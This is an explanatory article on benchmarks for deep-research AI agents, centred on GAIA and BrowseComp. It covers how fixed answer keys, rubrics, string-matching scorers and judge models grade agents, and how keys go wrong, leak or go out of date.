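# Deep-research benchmarks with fixed answer keys: design and limits

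## What deep-research agents do and what it means to grade them against a fixed key

A deep-research agent is a language model that plans, searches, reads many sources and returns a sourced answer or report. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025, and Google, Perplexity and Anthropic offer their own. Benchmarks for comparing these agents consist of research tasks and a method for scoring the results. Many use an answer key, which the makers fix in advance as the correct or expected result. The key can be a short answer, a list, a reference report or a rubric. The score measures agreement with the key, and how well it reflects the quality of the research depends on the key's form, who wrote it and when.

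### How the agents work

The agent in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) has three tools: web search, web fetch and a stop command. A search returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet. A fetch returns the text of one page. The model calls these tools repeatedly, choosing each call based on what it has already read, and then writes its report from the pages it has gathered. Older "retrieval-augmented generation" systems mostly followed a fixed procedure in which a program looked up passages in a prepared collection and the model answered from those, with little chance to search for something else.

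*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, splits the work into planning, gathering information, managing memory and writing. A long search turns up more text than a model can use effectively at once, so the agent has to store some findings and drop others. One simple agent, in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), writes a plan on its first turn. On later turns it can search, draft or revise the report, or condense everything so far into a summary that it carries forward. Because it can draft while it is still searching, it can search again to fill gaps in the draft. Its last step is to output the finished report.

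An agent asked for the outlook for electric cars might begin with separate searches for recent sales, prices and government policy. It might then find two sales totals for the same year that do not match, look up what each publisher counts, and rewrite the paragraph it had drafted from the first. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company FutureSearch, lists the steps a human researcher would take on jobs like this. The last two, reconciling sources that contradict each other and deciding when to stop, are the difficult ones. It is hard to know when to stop because someone who is listing countries that meet some criterion, and has found 38, cannot tell from the list whether there is a 39th.

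There is no agreed line between ordinary search and deep research. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a threshold of at least 20 passages of text found through at least 10 queries, with some non-trivial reasoning. Commercial agents can go well beyond that. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes runs of 5 to 30 minutes that draw on hundreds of sources.

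### Why the output is hard to grade

Research answers are hard to check, most obviously because they are long. Those collected for *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would be more than 5,000 words in English. A careful reader would have to check many separate statements and their sources. The mistakes are also often easy to miss. Bosse and colleagues warn of credible-looking numbers that rest on a slightly different definition or are out of date.

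It is also hard to decide what to compare the report with. Two analysts could write outlooks for the electric car market, one arranged by region and the other by what drives prices, with hardly a sentence in common, and both could be excellent. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, call it "almost impossible" to establish a definitive correct answer for complex research questions. The facts also change after a benchmark is written. Existing evaluation methods largely assume short searches and static answers, according to *AgentSearchBench*, a benchmark of tasks that need live browsing.

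The benchmarks by Bosse and by Du have nearly the same name and are easy to confuse. Du's DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, and each calls for a full report. Bosse's Deep Research Bench, from FutureSearch, started with 89 tasks, and FutureSearch now lists 169. Its tasks mostly call for numbers, sources, lists and datasets, which the agents look for in a large store of saved web pages. FutureSearch abbreviates its benchmark to "DRB", but the initials fit both, so it is worth checking which benchmark a "DRB score" comes from before comparing it with other scores.

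### One question, four keys

The simplest key belongs to a short-answer benchmark, in which every question has one brief correct answer. But the answer to a question like "What were worldwide sales of electric cars in 2025?" depends on which vehicles are counted. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) puts sales above 20 million, including battery electric cars and plug-in hybrids but not fuel-cell vehicles. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Global EV sales reach 20.7 million units in 2025, growing by 20%* (2026) counts light-duty vehicles as well as passenger cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *EV Monthly Recharge, January 2026* (2026), an industry newsletter, also gives 20.7 million, but includes fuel-cell vehicles. If "electric" means battery-only, the answer is about 13 million, since battery cars made up 65% of the IEA's total.

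The question writer has to settle the definition, name the source and choose a tolerance. A grader can then quickly check whether the agent reached the right number. The key doesn't cover how the agent got there, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer found through an hour of reading. An answer that lays out all the counts and explains why they differ would be more useful to most people than a bare "20 million", but it earns no extra credit and might even fail if the grader expects a single figure.

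A list key suits a question such as "In which countries did electric cars make up at least 10% of new car sales in 2025?" Around 40 countries qualified by the IEA's data, according to Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026* (2026). Graders usually score lists by precision, the share of returned items that are correct, and recall, the share of correct items that the agent returned. Suppose the key has 40 countries and an agent returns 30, of which 27 are on the key. Its precision is 27/30, or 90%, and its recall is 27/40, or 67.5%.

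Either number alone is easy to game. An agent that returned only Norway would have perfect precision and a recall of 2.5%, while one that returned every country on earth would have perfect recall and terrible precision. Many benchmarks therefore combine the two in an F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives about 77% for the agent with 27 correct countries. When nobody can compile a complete list, Bosse and colleagues score recall alone and usually cap the number of items an agent may return. A table key adds columns, so a grader can also check the sales share entered beside each country.

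List keys can test breadth, which a single figure cannot. But when every item counts equally, the score doesn't reflect importance. Leaving out China, with more than 13 million electric cars sold in 2025, lowers an agent's recall exactly as much as leaving out Uruguay, with 13,500. The list also can't be used to grade an explanation of why any of these countries crossed the threshold.

For the open-ended version of the question (what is the outlook for electric cars to 2035?), a grader can compare the agent's report with a finished one, called a reference report. DeepResearch Bench works this way. The IEA's own outlook could serve as the reference. In its executive summary, the IEA expects electric car sales of 23 million in 2026, or 28% of all cars sold, and a share of around 50% in 2035. It attributes the growth to falling relative costs and tighter emissions standards, and discusses how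 the conflict in the Middle East might affect oil prices and total car sales. A grader can then judge whether the agent's report has similar coverage and depth and is as well organised. But the comparison does not test the reference itself, so if the reference has no chapter on battery recycling, the grader has nothing to compare with an agent's excellent chapter on it.

A rubric takes the report apart instead. It is a list of criteria, often weighted, each of which a report meets or fails. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark built from requests to Perplexity's research agent, has about 39 criteria per task on average, roughly half of them on factual accuracy. Some carry negative weights, for faults such as unsupported claims. A small invented rubric for the electric car outlook might look like this, with one report's results filled in:

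| Criterion | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the IEA's expected share for 2026 as 28% | +10 | met |
| Separates battery electric cars from plug-in hybrids | +8 | met |
| Explains that the 2035 share comes from scenarios | +6 | not met |
| Names a policy change that could reduce sales | +4 | met |
| Presents a forecast as settled fact | −10 | met |

"Met" on the last line is bad news, because it means that the report commits the fault. *DRACO* adds up the weights of all the criteria met, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and cuts off the result at 0 and 100%:

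$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right)\right)$$

The report scores (10 + 8 + 4 − 10) / 28, or 43%. Without the overconfident forecast, it would score 79%. The drop is this large because someone chose to set the penalty at 10 rather than 3.

Rubrics are the most flexible of the four forms because they can check specific facts and reasoning inside a long text. They miss any error that their criteria don't cover. A report that put India's electric share at 14% (the IEA has it at nearly 4%) would lose no points under the rubric above. Longer rubrics narrow that gap but are harder to write well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a trade-off between expert authors, who cannot write criteria for every question, and automatic generation, which risks lower quality.

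The agent is not supposed to see the key, whatever form the key takes. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes an evaluation in which the agent receives only the original task and the testers reserve rubrics and reference reports for scoring.

### Checking by program and by judge model

A program can then compare the answer with the key cheaply. GAIA, a benchmark of short factual questions, uses string matching, in which a program tidies up the agent's answer and tests whether it equals the stored one. The same input always gets the same verdict, and anybody can rerun the check. But because the program compares characters rather than meaning, it can treat two names for the same thing as different answers. Bosse and colleagues give the example of "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". In the list of countries, "Türkiye" and "Turkey", or "Viet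 Nam" and "Vietnam", would cause the same problem. Benchmark makers can write rules for the variants they foresee, or word their questions so that few variants exist.

The alternative is a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the key or a report meets a criterion. For a rubric, the judge typically receives the task, the report and one criterion, and returns yes or no. *DRACO* also has it write a short justification. A judge model easily handles "Türkiye", and for full reports there is little choice, because string matching cannot establish that a report explains where a forecast came from.

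Using a model as the judge adds uncertainty, however. Two judge models might disagree, as two people might, about whether one vague sentence about "different scenarios" counts as an explanation. Benchmark makers can measure the problem with a meta-evaluation, which tests the grading method, usually by comparing its grades with those of human experts. Even a judge that always agreed with the experts would, in most set-ups, still be applying the key it was given, so it would mark a correct figure wrong if the rubric had an incorrect one.

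### How keys go bad

A key can be wrong or incomplete from the start, and the country list leaves room for several such errors. The IEA's text puts the United States at "just below 10%" in one place and "around 10%" in another, so a hurried compiler who used the rounded figure would wrongly include it. The sources disagree more about Ethiopia. Retail data show slightly over 2,000 new electric cars there between 2021 and 2025, but the vehicle licensing authority reports 15,000 from 2022 to 2024 and says about half of all new cars sold in 2024 were electric. A compiler could defend leaving Ethiopia out. But if it belongs on the list, an agent that finds the licensing figures and includes it will lose precision even though it did better research than the compiler.

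Some answer keys rest entirely on human judgement. In one type of task in FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench, the agent estimates the probability that a claim is true, and its score depends on how close its estimate is to that of human analysts. Bosse and colleagues concede that an agent with better judgement than the analysts could score lower than a less capable agent.

A correct key can also go out of date. The IEA's May outlook gave an expected share of 28% for 2026. Its later update, *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026), includes second-quarter sales and raises that share to 29%. It also reports that electric car sales in China, which the agency had earlier expected to grow, are now likely to stay near their 2025 level. An agent that reported the newer forecast would fail the first line of the rubric above. Benchmark makers can keep revising their keys, or they can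 have agents search a frozen corpus, a fixed set of stored documents that replaces the live web during a test. A frozen corpus keeps the evidence consistent with the key, but the benchmark then no longer tests the agent on the web its users have.

Finally, a key can leak. An agent may find a page that contains the benchmark's own question and its answer, so that one search replaces the research. This is usually called search-time contamination. It differs from finding car sales figures online to answer a question about car sales, which is the task itself. A model may also have been trained on the answers, in which case it doesn't need to search at all. OpenAI found the answers to GAIA "widely leaked online" when it tested its agent in 2025, and blocked several websites for that reason. FutureSearch took precautions against both kinds of leak. The answers to about a quarter of its original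 tasks come from research that others had already published, and it blocks agents from those pages during those tasks. It also published only eight sample tasks and kept the full set private.

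## GAIA: short answers checked by string matching

A group from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released GAIA in November 2023, more than a year before ChatGPT had a deep-research agent. They designed it to test AI assistants in general. Developers of research agents adopted it because many of its questions require an agent to look up several facts on the web and combine them into one answer.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions written by people, each with one correct answer: a number, a few words or a short list. Some come with a file, such as a photograph or a spreadsheet. The researchers published the answers to 166 questions for developers to practise on and withheld the answers to the other 300. To get a score on those 300, developers have to submit their answers to a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

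In one of the easier questions, the agent has to find how many people enrolled in a clinical trial of *H. pylori* in acne patients, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The key is 90. In a harder one, the agent gets a picture of a pint of ice cream and has to work out how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard. One of the hardest starts from a NASA picture of two astronauts. The agent must identify the astronaut group of the one who looks smaller, find the member of that group who spent the least time in space, excluding any who never flew, and give his surname and his minutes in space. The key is "White; 5876".

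These are examples of Levels 1, 2 and 3. The levels are based on how many steps and tools the human annotators used. Level 1 generally means at most five steps and one tool, Level 2 means roughly five to ten steps with several tools, and Level 3 has no upper limit. The makers applied these definitions loosely. For example, the clinical trial question is Level 1, although its annotator logged eight steps. GAIA has 146 questions at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3.

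### Why the answers are so short

Mialon and colleagues wanted tasks that are laborious to do but easy to check. They compare this to proof of work, the scheme behind Bitcoin mining, in which a computer has to solve a problem that takes a lot of computation but whose solution anyone can verify quickly. An agent that makes a mistake anywhere in the astronaut question will usually get the wrong man or the wrong number of minutes, so "White; 5876" is decent evidence that it did the work. The analogy is imperfect because an agent may remember a GAIA answer from training or find it on a web page, whereas Bitcoin miners have no known way around the computation.

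The GAIA paper also describes problems with human grading and judge models. Human grading becomes less feasible as outputs get longer and more specialised. Judge models, it argues, have to be stronger than the models they grade, so they cannot be used on the newest and best ones, and they have biases such as preferring whichever answer comes first. The argument about strength applies mainly to grading without a key, because a judge can compare an answer with "90" without being able to find the 90 itself. The paper makes much the same point when it discusses future ways of grading an agent's reasoning.

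Short answers moved the effort from grading to question writing. Annotators had to base each question on a trustworthy source, make sure the answer was not on the internet in plain text, and avoid anything that would change over time. Two new annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 drafts, 68% passed unchanged, but only 47% of those at Level 3 did. The rest were repaired or dropped. Writing and checking each question took about two hours of annotators' time.

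The human score of 92% comes from the same exercise and is the share of the checkers' answers that were right on the drafts that passed. It slightly overstates human accuracy because it excludes questions that both checkers got wrong. A draft passed only if at least one of its two checkers agreed with the writer.

### How the scorer works

Hugging Face's published scoring program is short enough to follow by hand. It first checks the form of the key, which determines how it treats the agent's answer.

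1. **The key is a number.** The program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer, converts what is left to a number and tests whether the two are equal. "$5,876" would match a key of 5876. "90 patients" would not match 90, because the program cannot convert the word "patients". There is no tolerance, so 4.58 fails against a key of 4.6.
2. **The key contains a comma or a semicolon.** The program treats it as a list. It cuts both the key and the answer at every comma and semicolon, and if the two have different numbers of pieces, the answer is wrong. Otherwise it compares the pieces in order, numbers as above and words without regard to spaces or capitals. Every piece has to match, so four correct items out of five earn nothing, and neither do five correct items in the wrong order.
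3. **The key is anything else.** The program removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from both texts and tests whether they are identical. "Sea gull" matches "seagull", but "the seagull" doesn't.

A standard prompt covers most of this with instructions for agents to leave out articles, abbreviations, units and commas within numbers, unless the question specifies otherwise.

The astronaut question does specify otherwise, ending with the instruction "Use commas as thousands separators in the number of minutes." An agent that follows this instruction will answer "White; 5,876". Because the key contains a semicolon, the program takes the second route and splits the key into two pieces, "White" and "5876". It splits the answer at both the semicolon and the comma, which gives three pieces, "White", "5" and "876". The answer fails because it has more pieces than the key. An agent that ignores the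 instruction and writes "White; 5876" passes. If the question had asked only for the minutes, the first route would have removed the comma and both versions would have passed.

One such question makes little difference to an overall score, but it is the paper's own example for Level 3, and anyone who saw only the percentage would not notice the failure. Some developers have supplemented exact matching. The documentation of OpenJarvis' *gaia exact*, a scorer from outside the GAIA group, describes a language model as a fallback, which might well accept "White; 5,876". Two published GAIA scores may therefore come from different graders.

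### Dates, page versions and ambiguous wording

Many GAIA questions tie a fact to a date or to a version of a page. The astronaut question is about time in space "as of August 2023", and the ice cream question uses the standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints 27 of the Level 1 questions, including one about a baseball player's number as of July 2023, one about a chemistry textbook "as compiled 08/21/2023" and one that permits the latest 2022 version of English Wikipedia.

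The date keeps the key correct even if the page is later edited, but the agent has to find the old version of the page. That is easy on Wikipedia, which keeps its old versions, and can be impossible on a site that overwrites them. The clinical trial question gives a date for the trial but not for the page, so if the registry revised its enrolment figure, an agent that read the revised record would fail. Mialon and colleagues say that the benchmark has held up well because they chose evidence that was likely to last. But they expected it to decay as pages disappeared and answers entered training data, and they suggested replacing broken questions every year.

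Rounding also gives some protection. One of the 27 questions asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. At roughly 21 kilometres an hour over roughly 356,000 kilometres, he would need about 17 thousand hours, and a small correction to either figure would not change the rounded answer.

That question is also ambiguous about the form of its answer. "How many thousand hours" suggests 17, but the instructions to round to the nearest 1,000 hours and omit comma separators make sense only for 17000. Both answers reflect the same research and arithmetic, but the scorer can accept only one. The paper concedes that some ambiguities probably survived its checks. Two human checkers who read a question the same way as its writer would not notice a second reading.

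### Scores from 2023 to 2026

When GAIA launched, GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of the questions correctly, compared with 92% for humans. It scored 30% at Level 1, 10% at Level 2 and 0% at Level 3. These scores overstate what GPT-4 could do on its own, because the testers picked the plugins by hand for each question. AutoGPT, an early agent that chose its own tools, scored 14% at Level 1 and almost zero at Level 2. The human checkers needed about 7 minutes for a Level 1 question and 18 for a Level 3 question.

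By 2025, the best agents were answering well over half of the questions, and the results had become harder to attribute to the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested 14 models on the public questions, of which the current version has 165. They used two scaffolds. A scaffold is everything around the model: the prompts, the tools and the program that decides what happens next. One was Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, built for this sort of task, and the other was their own general-purpose agent. Some models did far better in one than in the other ("High" marks a larger allowance for reasoning before the model answers):

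| Model | General-purpose agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 64.2% ($122) | 35.8% ($114) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% ($273) | 57.6% ($1,686) |
| o4-mini Low | 58.2% ($73) | 47.9% ($81) |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% ($74) | 50.3% ($110) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% ($8) | 19.4% ($19) |

The ranking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet High and Claude Opus 4 depends on the scaffold. Sonnet scored twice as high as Opus 4 in the left-hand column, but Opus 4 led by more than 20 points in the right-hand column. Neither scaffold is better for every model, and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same in both.

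Cost was an equally poor predictor of score. Claude Opus 4 High in the general-purpose agent had the highest score overall, 64.8%, and cost $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet High came second, one question behind, for less than a fifth of the price. Opus 4 in Open Deep Research cost about $10 per question and scored lower than both.

Most of these were single runs, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Opus 4 rose from 30.3% to 64.8% in the same scaffold when it had more room to reason, and reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent that hits a provider's usage limit can fail silently, and the test then counts the missing answer as wrong.

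Even without such faults, the same agent gives different answers on different days. Kher and colleagues ran a small OpenAI model with web search repeatedly on their 27 questions. In one run, with the randomness in its word choice turned off, it answered 17 correctly, or 63%. Over many runs with ordinary randomness, it averaged about 54%, and it answered only about six of the questions correctly in more than 90% of runs.

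The search engine also affects the score. In *JoyAgent-JDGenie*, a report from the retailer JD.com, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed only their agent's search engine. The agent scored 75.2% with Google, 70.9% with DuckDuckGo and 58.8% with Bing. Combining the engines gave 68.5%, worse than Google alone. They suggest that Google did best because their connection to it let the agent filter results by date, place and category. If so, part of the 16-point gap between Google and Bing exists because GAIA often ties its questions to dates, and the gap might shrink on questions about the present.

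The same team doubted that the three levels measure difficulty for machines, since reading an image or operating a web page is trivial for a person and hard for many agents. The 2025 runs show signs of this. On *GAIA Benchmark*, the results page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, o4-mini Low scored 51% on Level 2 and 54% on Level 3. But the public set has only 26 Level 3 questions, so each is worth almost four points, and a three-point reversal could easily be luck.

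By 2026, agents had caught up with the human score. An entry from CustomGPT.ai on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, scored 93.4% on the questions whose answers are withheld. It scored 98% at Level 1, 92% at Level 2 and 88% at Level 3, close to or above the human checkers at every level. Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard for the public questions, calling it "no longer informative".

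The entry lists GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among its models, both from August 2025. In Open Deep Research, Kapoor and colleagues had measured 62.8% for GPT-5 and 28.5% for Opus 4.1. The two tests used different questions, but the withheld ones do not seem to be easier, since the JD.com agent scored 75.2% on the public set and 67.1% on the withheld set. So most of the rise to 93% probably didn't come from newer models. Better scaffolding or combining several models could explain it. Repeated submissions may also have helped, because even with the answers withheld, every submission returns a score and a developer can keep whichever changes raised it.

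### What a correct answer is evidence of

A correct GAIA answer shows that a whole system, including its model, scaffold and search engine, arrived at a particular fact and wrote it in the required form. For most questions, a blind guess has almost no chance of being correct. A developer who changes one part of an agent can therefore use GAIA to check whether the agent still works, provided that everything else stays fixed and there are enough runs.

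A correct answer is weaker evidence of how the agent reached it. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade the method, because several methods can be valid and there was no simple way to score them. In the astronaut question, an agent that mistook the smaller astronaut for another member of the same group would still give the correct answer, White and 5,876 minutes. Memory can also replace some of the searching. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorized the intermediate facts. Only closed-book tests can show how much of a current score comes from memory. About six of the 27 questions that Kher and colleagues used are self-contained puzzles that require no research, including a sentence written backwards and a translation into an invented language.

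The larger gap is in the choice of sources. A researcher looking for the legal minimum for butterfat in ice cream would check the federal regulation. GAIA's question specifies Wikipedia's 2020 account of it instead, so an agent that used the regulation would be marked wrong if the two differed. Naming the source gives the question a single answer, but it also means the agent doesn't have to decide which source to trust. The agent also never has to explain a disagreement between sources, say how sure it is or decide whether it has read enough to write a balanced account.

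Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that a real user would ask an under-specified question, and that a good assistant would respond by citing its sources or relying on the most trustworthy one. They left under-specified questions and this use of sources out of GAIA because both are difficult to grade factually.

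## BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus: hard-to-find facts on the live web and in a frozen collection

OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions don't name the source that holds the answer, whereas many GAIA questions do. Each one describes a person, place, work or event through scattered details, and the agent has to work out what the details have in common and where on the web they appear. As in GAIA, the answers are short, so they are quick to check.

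### Questions written backwards

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers started with the answer. They then collected properties of it that should together fit nothing else, and wrote a question that gave the properties but not the name. One question describes a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than thirty years.

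This question is laborious to solve because nobody publishes an index of television series by the occupation of the actors' fathers. But anyone who has the title can confirm it by reading a few biographies. To keep the questions difficult, the question writers made sure that another person could not find the answer within ten minutes. They also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep-research agent failed to answer them.

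A judge model grades the answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for its judge. The judge receives the question, the agent's response and the answer key, then picks out the agent's final answer and decides whether it differs meaningfully from the key. Numbers may be off by a small margin, but there is no partial credit. The judge must not solve the problem itself or argue for any other answer.

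Using a judge avoids the formatting failures of GAIA's string matching. "White; 5,876" would pass against a key of "White; 5876". OpenRouter's *BrowseComp*, a results page from a company that sells access to many models, gives "1988 to 1996" and "1988-96" as an example of a match. The judges also seem reliable at this narrow job. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 200 graded answers from BrowseComp-Plus and similar benchmarks by hand and disagreed with the judge once. Under these instructions, however, the judge cannot detect when an agent has found a different answer that fits the question equally well.

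### Why a second answer may fit

The writer of the television question could check that the chosen series fits every clue. To rule out all the others, the writer would have had to check the cast of every short-lived series of the decade, including the birthplaces and parents of minor actors, and much of that information is probably not online. The writer therefore had to rely on the combination of clues being rare.

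Question writers can easily underestimate how rare a combination of clues must be to identify a single answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 short-lived series aired in the 1990s and that each of the three clues about the cast is true of one series in ten. If the clues are independent, on average about one series other than the intended one will fit all three. The chance that no other series fits is only about 37%. A fourth clue of the same kind raises it to about 90%, and a fifth to 99%. Extra clues therefore make a second answer much less likely, but they can't prove that there isn't one.

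The difficulty checks don't catch faulty questions either, and they may let more of them through. If a clue is false, people and models will struggle to find the answer, so the question will look hard. If a question has two correct answers, a model that gives the one that isn't in the answer key will appear to have failed.

Makers of later benchmarks have searched for rival answers. For *K-BROWSECOMP*, a set of Korean questions in the same style, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) inspected the cases in which a tested model gave a concrete answer that differed from the key. This catches only the rivals that some model proposes. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent search for plausible alternatives and find evidence that each one fails at least one condition. If the agent finds no evidence either way for an alternative, they reject the question. They still describe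 the check as best-effort, because a guarantee would require reading all 553 million documents in their collection, and even that would not rule out rival answers elsewhere on the web.

### Scores of 90%, with different search engines

BrowseComp was very hard when it came out. According to Allabadi and colleagues, most of the systems that OpenAI tested scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50% with specialised methods and a lot of computation. Allabadi and colleagues tested an open-source agent, two commercial systems from Anthropic and Google, and their own improved agent on 60 of the questions. Their agent answered six correctly, and the other three systems answered none.

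By September 2026, the best models scored about 90% on BrowseComp. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. These are each model's highest scores at any level of reasoning effort. Some higher scores come from running several agents on each question. Steel.dev's leaderboard, *BrowseComp*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% with a single agent and 88.5% with several. It ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first at 92.2%, which is probably also a multi-agent score, since LLM Reference lists the model's 90.4% separately from a multi-agent result.

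It is hard to say how far this skill extends beyond BrowseComp. Lee and colleagues cite a BrowseComp score of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and measured 45.7% on their own Korean questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were 83.4% and 30.0%. Part of the drop may come from their limit of ten searches per question.

OpenRouter's tests show how much such conditions matter. It kept the model fixed and changed the company that supplied the search results and the maximum number of search turns:

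| Search provider | Turns | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 35.8% | 46.3% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Exa | 1 | 29.4% | 46.7% |
| Exa | 5 | 52.5% | 60.1% |
| Exa | 25 | 82.2% | 77.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead with one turn and behind with 25. With five turns, Opus 5 is slightly ahead when the search provider is Perplexity and clearly behind when it is Exa. The runs covered different numbers of questions (573 for the 89.0% score and 1,241 for the 77.8% score), so small differences in the table mean little. OpenRouter's agents also read only excerpts of search results, not whole pages, which lowers all the scores.

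In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.7 points, or about nine questions. In OpenRouter's tests, switching search providers changed Opus 5's score by almost seven points. So unless both models used the same search service with the same limits, that lead is no reason to think Astra is better at research.

A live test also can't be repeated exactly. Allabadi and colleagues noticed that the same query returned differently ranked pages each time. They had their agent send every query several times and keep the pages that came up most often. This reduces the variation within a day, but it can't recover a page that has since changed or disappeared. And because search companies don't publish how they rank pages, if a score falls between March and June, researchers can't tell whether the agent, the ranking or the web is responsible.

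### From 1,266 questions to 830

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the University of Waterloo, built BrowseComp-Plus to remove this problem. They kept BrowseComp's questions and answers but replaced the web with a frozen corpus that anyone can download. BrowseComp does not list the pages that support its answers, so they first had to find evidence for each question.

BrowseComp-Plus used OpenAI's o3 model with web search to find pages that support the clues in each question. It gave o3 both the question and the correct answer, and asked for a table listing each clue, the address of a page that supports it, and the relevant content of that page. This is much easier than solving the question, but o3 still failed on 124 questions because it either formatted its output wrongly or declined to answer out of low confidence, which left 1,142 questions.

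A program then tried to download the pages, but o3 had made up some of the addresses, and some real pages failed to download. Chen and colleagues dropped every question with any missing page, since an agent without that page might lack the evidence for a clue. This removed 137 more questions and left 1,005.

Fourteen university students checked the rest, which took them over 400 hours. They had to mark the passage that justified each clue and decide whether the evidence was enough for a person to answer the entire question. When it was not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They labelled a page as a "gold" document if a reader could get the final answer from it, even if the answer did not appear there word for word. For example, if the answer is that an author has seven publications, a page that lists all seven is a gold document. When Chen and colleagues compared a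 sample of the students' labels, the students agreed more than 80% of the time on average. In the end, 830 questions passed.

By then, BrowseComp-Plus had dropped a third of BrowseComp's questions, but this does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. Of the 436 dropped questions, 261 were removed before any student had looked at them, because o3 failed or pages were missing. For most of the 175 that the students removed, they could not find sufficient evidence in a reasonable time. Chen and colleagues also excluded 42 questions that require distances from Google Maps. The answers to these may be correct, but the distances cannot be looked up in a collection of documents.

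Some of the dropped questions were faulty. Thirteen had ambiguous or multiple answers, including one that asks for the username of the author of a story on an internet forum. The answer key is correct, but the forum also credits two other usernames. Another question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author of the intended book and the actor are two people with the same name.

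The students found these faults while looking for evidence to support the answer key. Nobody was assigned to look for other answers, so a question with a second, equally well-supported answer could easily pass. The process also favours questions whose evidence is on ordinary web pages that o3 can find and a program can download, so the remaining 830 questions may be somewhat easier than the original 1,266.

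Finally, the collection needed pages that could mislead an agent. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to break each question into simpler ones, about seven on average, and collected up to 100 Google results for each. For example, one BrowseComp question describes a humorous comic character (Plastic Man) who had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes. One of the simpler questions made from it is which shows had fewer than 50 episodes. Pages about such shows look relevant but mostly concern the wrong characters. With duplicates removed, the collection had 100,195 documents.

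### Changing only the retriever

With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could swap one part of an agent at a time. They focused mainly on the retriever, the program that ranks documents for a query. BM25, a retriever from the 1990s, counts the words shared by a query and a document and gives more weight to rare words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that converts texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It can find a page about a "police officer" for a query about "law enforcement".

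In both cases, a search returned the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. The models kept the same instructions, and only the retriever changed:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

With the better retriever, GPT-5 gained 14 points and needed slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2. The two Claude models and GPT-4.1 more than doubled their scores and overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been ahead of all three with BM25. Someone choosing between these four models by their live-web scores could not have separated the effect of the model from that of the search engine.

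BM25 can perform better than this table suggests. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues point to a later agent, Pi-Serini, that does well on BrowseComp-Plus with a well-configured BM25 and a longer list of results. The 14-point difference between the two retrievers therefore applies to one particular set-up, in which the agent sees only the beginnings of five documents. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer was not in the first 512 tokens of any gold document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

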